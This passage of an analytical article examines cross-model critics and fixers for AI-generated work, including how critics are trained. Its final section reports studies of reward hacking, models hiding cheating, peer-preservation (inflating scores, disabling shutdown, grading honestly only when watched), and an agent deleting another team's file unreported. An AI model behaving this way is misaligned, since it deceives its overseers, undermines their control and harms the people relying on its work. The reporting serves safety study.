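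GeekWire also reported a 13.8% improvement on DRACO, a test of 100 complex research tasks, without saying what the improvement was over. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), gives the figure as 13.88% over Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. The comparison is therefore with a rival, not with Microsoft's earlier version. The 13.88% is a relative gain, equal to 7.0 points, which implies scores of about 50 and 57.

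Perplexity's system and Microsoft's differ in much more than the presence of a critic, so the 13.88% difference is weak evidence about the value of splitting the work. Microsoft's own single-model Researcher is a better comparison. Adding Critique to it raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. These gains were statistically significant, and the overall improvement was significant in eight of the ten subject areas.

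Even this comparison changes two things at once, because Critique adds both a second pass and a second model. The announcement reports no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft. A second pass by GPT with the same instructions might have produced part of the gain, especially in presentation. The reviewer's checklist of reliable sources, completeness and sound citations also resembles DRACO's grading criteria.

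The announcement says the reviewer strengthens the report without becoming "a second author", yet the reviewer generates the improved report. The average score doesn't show how many sound passages the reviewer made worse. With contest programs, it is easy to count how many working programs a revision broke, because each one passes or fails. But a single revision can add a missing argument to a report and remove a correct qualification, and the grade reflects only the net effect.

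Anthropic's system uses one model family throughout and usually separates finding flaws from fixing them. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the company checks changes to its coding tool Claude Code, about 90% of which Claude writes. Before a developer opens a pull request (a proposal to add a change to the shared code), Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. On the pull request, several agents search for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security.

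Customers can buy a version of this. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says that the service posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines and neither approves nor blocks the change. The internal process is stricter because open findings stop a change from going in. Someone other than the reviewer then has to make the correction, which may be the human author or Claude. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that reviews a developer's change, fixes the findings it judges valid and then watches the pull request for up to seven days. Another option applies the findings directly to the developer's files.

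From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the reviewers' effect, because the process has many other layers, from automatic tests to gradual release. The reversal rate also leaves out bugs that nobody noticed or that the team fixed without reversing the change.

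*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) gives a more direct figure. In internal tests on producing structured files, adding a separate grader to check Claude's work against a list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop.

| System | Critic | Who makes the change | Comparison with a same-model critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Rubber Duck | GPT for Claude's work, Claude for GPT's | The original agent | None reported |
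| Microsoft's Critique | Claude for GPT's draft | The critic | None reported |
| Anthropic's code review | Separate Claude agents | The author, or a Claude agent on request | All critics are Claude, with no other family reported for comparison |

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) tried to supply what is missing from Anthropic's account by going through five weeks of logs from a setup in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews code after Claude has. In 45 of the 51 cases where Claude had already reviewed the change, the second model found at least one bug that held up. In 29 of the 51, it found a serious one.

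We can't tell from these numbers whether a different model was needed. There was no second Claude review to compare with, and in Song's experiments, two Claude sessions overlapped on only about half of the errors they found. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from a single large change, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Claude decided which findings held up. paddo calls the result a signal and not a benchmark.

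### Safeguards against broken work

A second pass can break sound work because the critic objects to something that isn't wrong, or because a justified repair goes badly. Asking the critic for evidence helps with mistaken objections. In nearly half of the false rejections that Jin and Chen collected, the reviewer claimed a logic error in the program, often without giving an input on which it would fail. They suggest making the reviewer name the exact requirement that the code violates and work through a counterexample.

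Anthropic's service has a step of this kind. After the first agents list possible bugs, others check each one against the code's actual behaviour and discard those that fail. In a deeper and more expensive version, agents independently reproduce every finding before it is reported. Customers can also add rules, such as requiring any claim about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, engineers at the company marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The false-alarm rate may be higher, because an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Unfiltered findings can be wrong much more often. About one in four findings from paddo's second models was wrong, and Claude rejected those before they reached the code. Osmani's command likewise calls for checking an outside review program's comments against the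 code instead of automatically following them.

Tests can catch bad repairs as well as bad objections. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix:

- If both pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the reviewer has broken a working program, and the filter again accepts the original.
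- If the original fails and the fix passes, the reviewer's objection stands.
- If both fail, the reviewer gets up to two more rounds with the failed tests in view. Its verdict stands if that settles nothing.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on the largest set. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases because some faulty programs passed the tests. The rise was clearest on the set with the least thorough tests.

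The size of the improvement is partly a result of the test setup. The filter used the tests that came with each set of tasks and others written by GPT-4o. A developer with tests that good could learn most of what the filter reveals by running them on the draft. The more practical lesson is to run the same tests on the draft and the revision, so that a revision that breaks something cannot replace a working draft.

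Osmani recommends three kinds of test for code that agents write. End-to-end tests run through a complete task as a user would, such as adding an item to a basket and paying for it. Property tests generate thousands of inputs in search of one that violates a stated rule, such as that decoding an encoded file must return the original. Differential tests give an old and a new version the same inputs and report any difference in output. Osmani suggests differential tests for moving a system to new software, but they also suit a critic's revision, because they can reveal whether a fix described as correcting one edge case also changes other results.

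The option to keep the draft matters most when the model that wrote it is strong. If a perfect check had chosen between the draft and the revision on every task in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Codex's reviews of Claude would have ended with 109 passes instead of 96. Claude's reviews of Codex would also have reached 109, up from 104, and so would Claude's reviews of itself. That is only three more than Claude achieved without a review, so a perfect check would have prevented the harm without making the second pass very valuable.

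Without good tests, there is no such check, and the obvious substitute is the writer's own judgement. The process can include that judgement by having the critic report its objections to the writer instead of changing the draft. This works only if the writer can tell good objections from bad ones. The earlier experiments with small fixers showed that a weak fixer can damage a sound draft even when the critique is not misleading, so a critic that is clearly the better programmer may be the safer choice to make the change. If the critic is weaker, as Codex was with Claude's drafts, letting it overwrite the work is riskier than leaving the changes to the writer.

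A repair also needs checking once it is made. Other changes may have entered the shared code in the meantime, so Anthropic's process reruns the automatic checks on the latest version with the repair included. The customer-facing service can review the change after every update and close a comment once its problem is fixed. If a fault still gets through, the team can switch off the new feature or restore the earlier version.

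Repeated review can become a problem because each repair gives the critic something new to examine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Anthropic's documentation also suggests a rule that suppresses new minor complaints after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't set off another round about style.

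The limit also saves money. An average review by Anthropic's service takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, so three rounds on one change would cost roughly $45 to $75. Tests are much cheaper to repeat. Once an agent has written them, as Osmani points out, they run as ordinary software and use few additional tokens.

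## How should a critic be trained when another model acts on its advice?

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. A developer can also train a critic for the job, usually by reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's outputs a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Choosing the reward is the hard part, because a critic must both judge the draft and help the fixer, and it can be good at one and poor at the other.

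### Three possible rewards

Researchers have mainly rewarded critics in three ways:

verdict reward = 1 if the critic's verdict on the draft is correct, 0 if not

preference reward = share of comparisons in which a judge prefers this critique to another one of the same draft

repair reward = share of the fixer's revisions, written with this critique in view, that are right

The first critics of this kind were meant to help people. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human-written critiques, mainly of summaries. They found signs that even large models could recognise flaws they failed to put into words. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) learned from people's preferences between critiques of code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some, and settings that made it catch more bugs also made it invent more. A model acting on such critiques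 may try to fix an invented bug that a person could dismiss.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* compares the preference reward with a version of the repair reward that also works for essays and conversations. Llama models wrote drafts, and a critic wrote four critiques of each. The writer then produced five revisions of its draft with each critique. A judge model compared every revision with the draft and scored it 1 if it was better, 0.5 if equally good and 0 if worse. A critique's utility is the average of its five scores. If three revisions are better, one is equal and one is worse, the utility is 0.7. Training made the critic more likely to write high-utility critiques. For comparison, another critic learned from the same judge's choices between pairs of critiques.

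A critique that reads well does not always help the fixer most. On new prompts, the average utility of a Llama-3-8B critic rose from 0.76 to 0.84 with the utility reward and fell to 0.73 with the preference reward. On school mathematics problems, 71% of revisions were right with the utility-trained critic and 61% with the preference-trained one. People who compared the two critics' work on 200 drafts preferred the utility-trained critiques only narrowly (38% to 29.5%; the rest were ties), but they preferred the resulting revisions by 47.5% to 27%. The preference-trained critiques were often more thorough, but their suggestions were vaguer.

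### Rewarding successful repairs

For code, tests can decide whether a revision is right. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train a critic with a method called CTRL. The critic and the fixer both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic changed. The training had two steps:

1. The researchers ran each draft program and gave the model a hint based on the result, such as the error message from a failed test. The model wrote a critique with the help of the hint. It then learned to produce such critiques without the hint.
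2. The critic wrote a group of critiques of the same draft, and the fixer wrote one revision for each. A revision that passed all the tests earned 1, and any other earned 0. Critiques that scored above their group's average became more likely.

The critic learns nothing when every critique in a group leads to success or every one leads to failure. It therefore learns from drafts where the wording of the critique affects the outcome.

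The results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, show what changed. The table converts Xie and colleagues' figures, which are shares of all problems, into repair and breakage rates:

| Critic | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after step 1 | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
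| Qwen2.5-Coder after step 2 | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 5.3% | 26% | 10.7% |

The trained critic led to about as many repairs as GPT-4o, but performed better overall because revision broke fewer correct programs. However, the breakage rates are based on few programs, since only 8% of the drafts were correct. After five rounds of criticism and revision, accuracy reached 16.2% with the trained critic and 12.5% with GPT-4o.

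The repair reward barely improved the critic's verdicts, however. The critic's F1 score for telling right programs from wrong ones, averaged over both kinds, rose from 61.2% to 68.6% in the first step, which used the test results directly. The second step, which used the repair reward, added only half a point.

### Why successful repairs can train a poor judge

Suppose a fixer that is told to revise repairs 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 20% of right ones. One critic always says "revise". Another says it for 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. The table gives the expected number of right answers out of 100 after revision:

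| Critic | Starting with 20 right and 80 wrong | Starting with 80 right and 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "revise" | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Tells most drafts apart | 36.4 | 82.6 |

If training uses the first batch, the critic that can't tell right drafts from wrong ones gets more reward, because its advice fixes 24 wrong drafts and spoils only four right ones. On the second batch, its advice fixes six drafts and spoils 16, leaving fewer right drafts than before.

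Switching to a verdict reward doesn't solve the problem by itself. On the first batch, a critic that always outputs "revise" is correct on 80 of 100 drafts, while the more careful critic is correct on 74. With equal numbers of right and wrong drafts, the careful critic scores higher under either reward. The mix of drafts in training can matter as much as the reward formula.

Another weakness of the repair reward is that the critic's score also depends on the fixer. If the fixer can repair only one in ten correctly flagged drafts, the critic gets no reward for the other nine, just as if it had missed their flaws. A false alarm goes unpenalized if the fixer keeps the correct answer. The signal is even weaker when the fixer often fails to act on sound feedback.

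*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in a small critic trained on school mathematics. Rewarding the critic for a right revision, or for the change in correctness between draft and revision, made it cautious. It protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The similar results make sense because the two rewards differ only by the correctness of the draft, which the critic cannot change. A third reward, which gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one, produced an aggressive critic that repaired more wrong answers but did not break fewer right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

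Their solution was to train in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second uses

repair reward + weight × verdict reward − penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base for both the writer and the critic, the results were:

| Critic's training | Correct verdicts, MATH | Accuracy after revision, MATH | Accuracy after revision, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
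| No critic | – | 45.7% | 75.7% |
| Imitating example critiques | 67.6% | 51.8% | 78.8% |
| CTRL's method | 71.4% | 53.9% | 81.4% |
| Two stages | 85.2% | 58.4% | 87.7% |

Both stages contributed. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 48.6% on MATH. The score fell to 47.6% without the first stage, 45.9% without the second, and 47.3% without the second stage's verdict reward and penalty.

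### Why correct verdicts are not enough

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite failure in *RefCritic*. They first trained a critic to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the writer's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through weak reasoning, and its suggestions were too vague to act on.

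The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

total reward = verdict reward + λ × repair reward

The critic earns the repair reward only when the draft is wrong and the critic has called it wrong, so it earns nothing from a lucky revision of a draft it approved. The reward is the share of eight revisions that are right. To balance the training data, the researchers kept at most one right and one wrong draft for each problem.

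Because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, they set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps and to 1 for another 300. Accuracy after revision rose to 18.5% in the first phase and 21.2% in the second. A critic trained on verdicts alone for all 900 steps reached 19.6%, so the repair reward added only 1.6 points. On two other sets of competition problems, it added 1.3 and 2.1 points.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the verdict reward, even though imitating critiques with correct verdicts had achieved almost nothing. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning led the critic to examine drafts much more closely, with its critiques growing from about 500 tokens to 3,500. In *Critique-RL*'s test with the smaller model, by contrast, the second stage added more accuracy than the first (2.7 points against 1.7). The best balance between the rewards probably depends on the critic's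 starting skill and on how well the fixer uses advice.

Open-ended writing adds another difficulty, because a draft may improve on a second pass whatever the critic says. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* deals with this by having a judge read the request, draft, critique and revision together. The judge gives a high score if the critique names a real weakness, the fixer follows it and that particular weakness improves. The paper compares this combined reward with simpler ones, using Qwen3-8B as both critic and fixer. The drafts averaged 72.3 out of 100 on a writing test, and one revision changed the score as follows:

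| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for good critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for good revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic with the combined reward | +2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain was available without any critique. But a critique written for a different draft gave worse results than no critique, so the content of the advice mattered. The combined reward depends on the judgement of gpt-oss-120B, which could have its own biases. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the same work, and its scores identified the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts.

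### Does a trained critic help a different fixer?

If a critic learns only what suits one fixer, the developer has to retrain it whenever that fixer changes. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest recent test. Its method, Caddie, trains a critic to advise an agent in the middle of a task. The agent works up to a randomly chosen step, the critic writes 16 pieces of advice, and the agent continues from that step separately with each one. The reward is 1 if the agent then succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails. The critic and the agent in training were both Qwen3-4B. On the main task, MuSiQue, where answering a question requires combining several documents, the critic raised this agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9% when the agent searched a small set of supplied passages.

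The table gives the results when trained critics advised fixers from outside their training. The middle column shows the same critic before reinforcement learning.

| Method | New fixer | Test | No critic | Critic before | Critic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| CTRL | GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| CTRL | GPT-4o | MBPP+ (basic programming) | 77.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
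| Caddie | Qwen3-30B | MuSiQue, supplied passages | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% |
| Caddie | Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue, supplied passages | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Caddie | Kimi K3 | MuSiQue, supplied passages | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% |
| Caddie | Qwen3-30B | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | 19.9% | 20.5% | 20.8% |
| Caddie | Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | 26.7% | 23.7% | 27.5% |
| Caddie | Kimi K3 | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | 20.1% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
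| Critique-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 84.6% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Critique-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | TheoremQA | 21.6% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-72B | TheoremQA | 21.4% | 21.6% | 23.5% |

Using the trained critic beat using no critic in every row, but three of the gains were below one point. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained version did. Xi and colleagues present their results as showing that a trained critic helps stronger fixers, but they don't make clear whether they retrained the critic for each fixer.

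Kimi K3 gained a lot from the critic, even though the critic is a much smaller model. Something other than general ability may have held Kimi K3 back, since it did worse than Qwen3.8-27B when neither had a critic. The test limits the agent's context to 8,192 tokens and requires the final answer to match the reference wording almost exactly. A critic trained on this task could have learned to help with such requirements.

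Other tests gave similar results. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, the critics had not trained with Llama-3-70B. That model's revisions scored 87.5 on the utility scale (multiplied by 100) without a critique, 79.4 with an untrained Llama-3-8B critic, and between 89.1 and 93.6 with the five critics trained on utility. Polezhaev and colleagues also cite Advisor Models, an earlier method whose advisor trained with a cheap model and then helped frontier models. *RefCritic* tested its critic on stronger models only by removing answers before a vote, which shows that the critic's verdicts transferred but not whether its advice would.

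A critic does best with the fixer it trained with. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics*, three critics started as copies of Qwen3-8B, and each trained with a different fixer. Each then supplied critiques to improve Qwen3-8B as a writer. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised the writing score by 3.6 points, the one trained with Qwen3-4B by 2.8, and the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B by 2.3.

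A critic can become less useful as the model it advises improves. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their Qwen3-4B agent on MuSiQue until it scored 49.7% without a critic. The old critic then added only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. The old critic still added 4.8 points with Wikipedia as the source.

Different agents can need opposite advice. On a web research test, the small Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions to search further. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from being told to answer. The agents chose when to ask for help, so this comparison doesn't prove that the advice caused the difference.

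One response is to alternate between training the critic and training the writer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics*, three such rounds raised the writing score from 72.3 to 76.7. The score was 76.0 when each model trained in a single stage on the same total amount of data. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents. Second attempts guided by the critic scored higher than unguided ones throughout training, and this advantage grew towards the end.

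### Can a critic earn its reward by supplying the answer?

A repair reward depends only on the fixer's final answer, so a critic can earn it by solving the problem itself and giving the fixer the answer. Suppose the fixer repairs 40% of wrong drafts when it receives a good diagnosis, and the critic can solve 60% of those problems itself. If the fixer copies whatever answer it receives, the critic earns an average of 0.6 by supplying answers and 0.4 by diagnosing. Training would then push the critic towards supplying answers, so it would be fixing the drafts as well, even though the two models would still appear to have separate roles.

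Polezhaev and colleagues warn that solving the task itself can be the critic's best strategy on self-contained tasks such as mathematics. They therefore designed Caddie for tasks that require several actions the critic cannot take, such as searching or talking to a customer. They also instruct the critic not to answer the question. On the web research test, the critic mostly advised the agent either to search again or to stop and answer.

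A critic that helps a stronger model may still be doing so by giving it answers. After training on MuSiQue, the small Qwen3-4B agent answered 49.7% of questions alone, compared with 38.6% for Kimi K3. A critic of the same size could therefore have helped Kimi K3 by passing on answers.

The 2025 methods have less protection against leaked solutions, although the risk is greatest in mathematics and programming. Tang, Xiang and colleagues filtered their starting examples to remove critiques that might leak a solution, but the reward in later training does not penalize leaks. The reward formulas of CTRL and *Critique-RL* don't penalize them either. A developer could mask answers in the critique before the fixer reads it, as the *Feedback Friction* experiment did. Masking a final number is easy, but a critique can also reveal a solution by spelling out every step.

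Comparing the loop's accuracy with the critic's own accuracy as a solver would show whether the fixer adds anything. *Critique-RL* reports a related comparison on MATH problems. The writer reached 49.8% when trained directly to solve them, and 56.5% when trained with a method called SCoRe to correct itself. The untrained writer with the trained critic reached 58.4%. A critic from the same base model that only solved the problems from scratch would probably have done about as well as the directly trained writer, so the trained critic seems to have made some use of the drafts.

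A developer with access to the writer's parameters can train the writer instead of a critic. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, this worked slightly better than adding a critic (49.7% against 46.9%). Training the writer first and then a critic for it worked best, at 63.6%. If the writer is available only through a company's service, the developer may be unable to train it but can still train a separate critic.

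## Does a second model help against deliberate misconduct?

Most of the flaws discussed so far were honest mistakes. A model can also earn a passing score by exploiting a weakness in how its work is graded, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent may write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

Models that cheat often do so deliberately. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four developers tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the result. In 72% of the cases where a model cheated, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason openly about fooling the grader, and some that break an instruction they have just cited.

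Evidence about honest mistakes may not carry over to deliberate misconduct. A critic can help a writer that has misunderstood a problem, but a writer that has knowingly gamed a test learns little from being told so. The critic is then useful mainly if it reports the cheating to someone who can act, such as the developer or a different fixer. Test results can also mislead, because a successful cheat passes. If a faulty test fails a correct program, a safeguard that keeps whichever version passes more tests will keep the cheat instead.

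Removing a cheat takes three steps:

share of cheats removed = share recognised × share of those reported × share of those honestly repaired

Suppose the critic recognises 90% of cheats and reports half of those, and the fixer honestly repairs 80% of the reported ones. The loop removes 36% of the cheats. Perfect recognition would raise that only to 40%, but reporting every recognised cheat would raise it to 72%.

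### Inability and unwillingness to report

Models can recognise obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat and compared several ways of detecting it. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, uses language models to search transcripts for cheating because there are too many for people to read.

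A model that can recognise cheating may still not report it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

A denial doesn't prove that the model is unwilling to report cheating, though, because it may have treated the shortcut as a legitimate solution. A developer can test this by showing the same model the same transcript in a new session, without naming the author or attaching consequences to the verdict. If the model flags the cheating there but not in the original setting, it can recognize the cheating, and something about the original setting keeps it from reporting it. Models' lenient ratings of their own harmful actions fit this pattern. If the model misses the cheating in both settings, it probably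 needs more evidence, or the developer needs a more capable critic.

### Do models protect other models?

A critic from another model family has no work of its own to defend, but it may still protect the writer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model. All eight sometimes tried to protect the other model without being asked, for instance by putting deliberate errors in their answers or disabling a shutdown process.

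Fortune (2026) reported that some of these models, acting as critics, inflated the scores of weak peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a critic appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and falsified the scores when it thought they were not.

This protection seems to depend more on the models' relationship and the stakes than on whether they belong to the same family. The models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99%. When experimenters replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score, the four models they tested did not protect the AI more strongly than the person. The original researchers told Fortune that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or something like solidarity among AIs, and this result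 fits the first explanation better. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a shared model family, so critic models may still favour models from their own family.

A critic that is the same model as the writer can be strict when little is at stake. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna review programs in which other copies of the same model had cheated. It rejected 171 of 172. A rejection only labeled the program and did not shut anything down. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the difference in stakes is only a likely explanation for the difference in strictness.

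*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model identities from everything a supervising model reads, but does not test this. Hiding identities may not be enough if the critic still knows that a bad grade will shut the writer down. A developer can also withhold from the critic the consequences of the grade and any history of cooperation between the two models.

Reporting does not always stop the misconduct. Vaid cites an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which some agents reported a cheat to their group but had no way to stop it. In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

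### How one accepted cheat spreads

Vaid also studied how seeing another agent's cheat affects an agent. The 17 experiments had 20,111 agent sessions in total, most with gpt-5.6-luna. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and predicted range of results. This preregistration makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it.

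Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected based on the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison alone could mislead, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats to see and more cheating. Vaid therefore planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats:

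| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar jump to one sentence telling agents that programs passing the visible tests are accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

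An accepted cheat may spread because agents take it as permission or because it shows them a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label, which is evidence that permission matters. But most agents still copied a rejected cheat, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

Rejecting a cheat gave only weak protection. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In the experiment with the strict reviewer, 59 of 172 workers (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected. We can't tell how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway, because the experiment had no matching group that saw no cheat, and in Vaid's other experiments between 0% and 44% of this model's agents cheated with an empty record.

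### What the critic and the fixer should read

A fixer that reads the writer's full history may see both the cheat and a message that the cheat passed the tests. Vaid's results suggest that this could lead the fixer to cheat too, even if the critic has objected. Using a separate fixer doesn't remove the risk. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

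A fresh context reduced cheating in a related test. Agents first solved a problem where they could see a cheat that had been accepted, then received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. The fresh agent was the same model, so removing most of the carry-over did not require a different model.

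Reading cheating code seems less dangerous for a critic than for a fixer. The strict reviewer read the cheating programs and still rejected nearly all of them. A critic may also need the full history, because the writer's reasoning can reveal an intent to fool the grader that the program alone does not show. A developer could give the critic the full history and give the fixer only the requirements and the critic's objection. Vaid did not test this arrangement but recommends studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

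The critic should explain its objection and not just reject the work. In an experiment where the record had no "accepted" or "rejected" labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 18 of 84 after an honest agent posted a message that named the faulty test and the rule. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two.

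The timing of a warning also matters. After the same warning, 20% of agents used a cheat that had no label, but 82% used one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. In a revision loop, the critic should likewise finish its review before the fixer receives any message that the draft has passed.

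The instructions should also let the fixer return the task with an explanation instead of a passing program. If a test is wrong, no correct program will pass it, so a fixer that must return a passing program can succeed only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 did return an explanation in Vaid's experiment, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

### Cheating rates differ within model families

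Using a different model from the writer as the fixer can make cheating much less or much more likely. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, with others that Faisal reports. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

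| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences in cheating rates are uncertain, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so Gemini 4 Neon may be a much safer choice to fix Gemini 3.8 Flash's work, even though both come from the same developer. Handing GPT-6.2 Astra's work to Gemini 3.8 Flash would add a different perspective but probably far more cheating.

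The ranking can change with the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. A fixer often receives the problems that the writer could not solve honestly, so a developer should compare candidates on tasks as hard as the ones they will have to repair.

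A model's cheating rate also doesn't show whether the model would report another model's cheating. A developer has to test a critic for that separately, using transcripts of known misconduct.

Changing the task environment may help more than changing the model. In Thaman's benchmark, simple measures that made shortcuts harder to use lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

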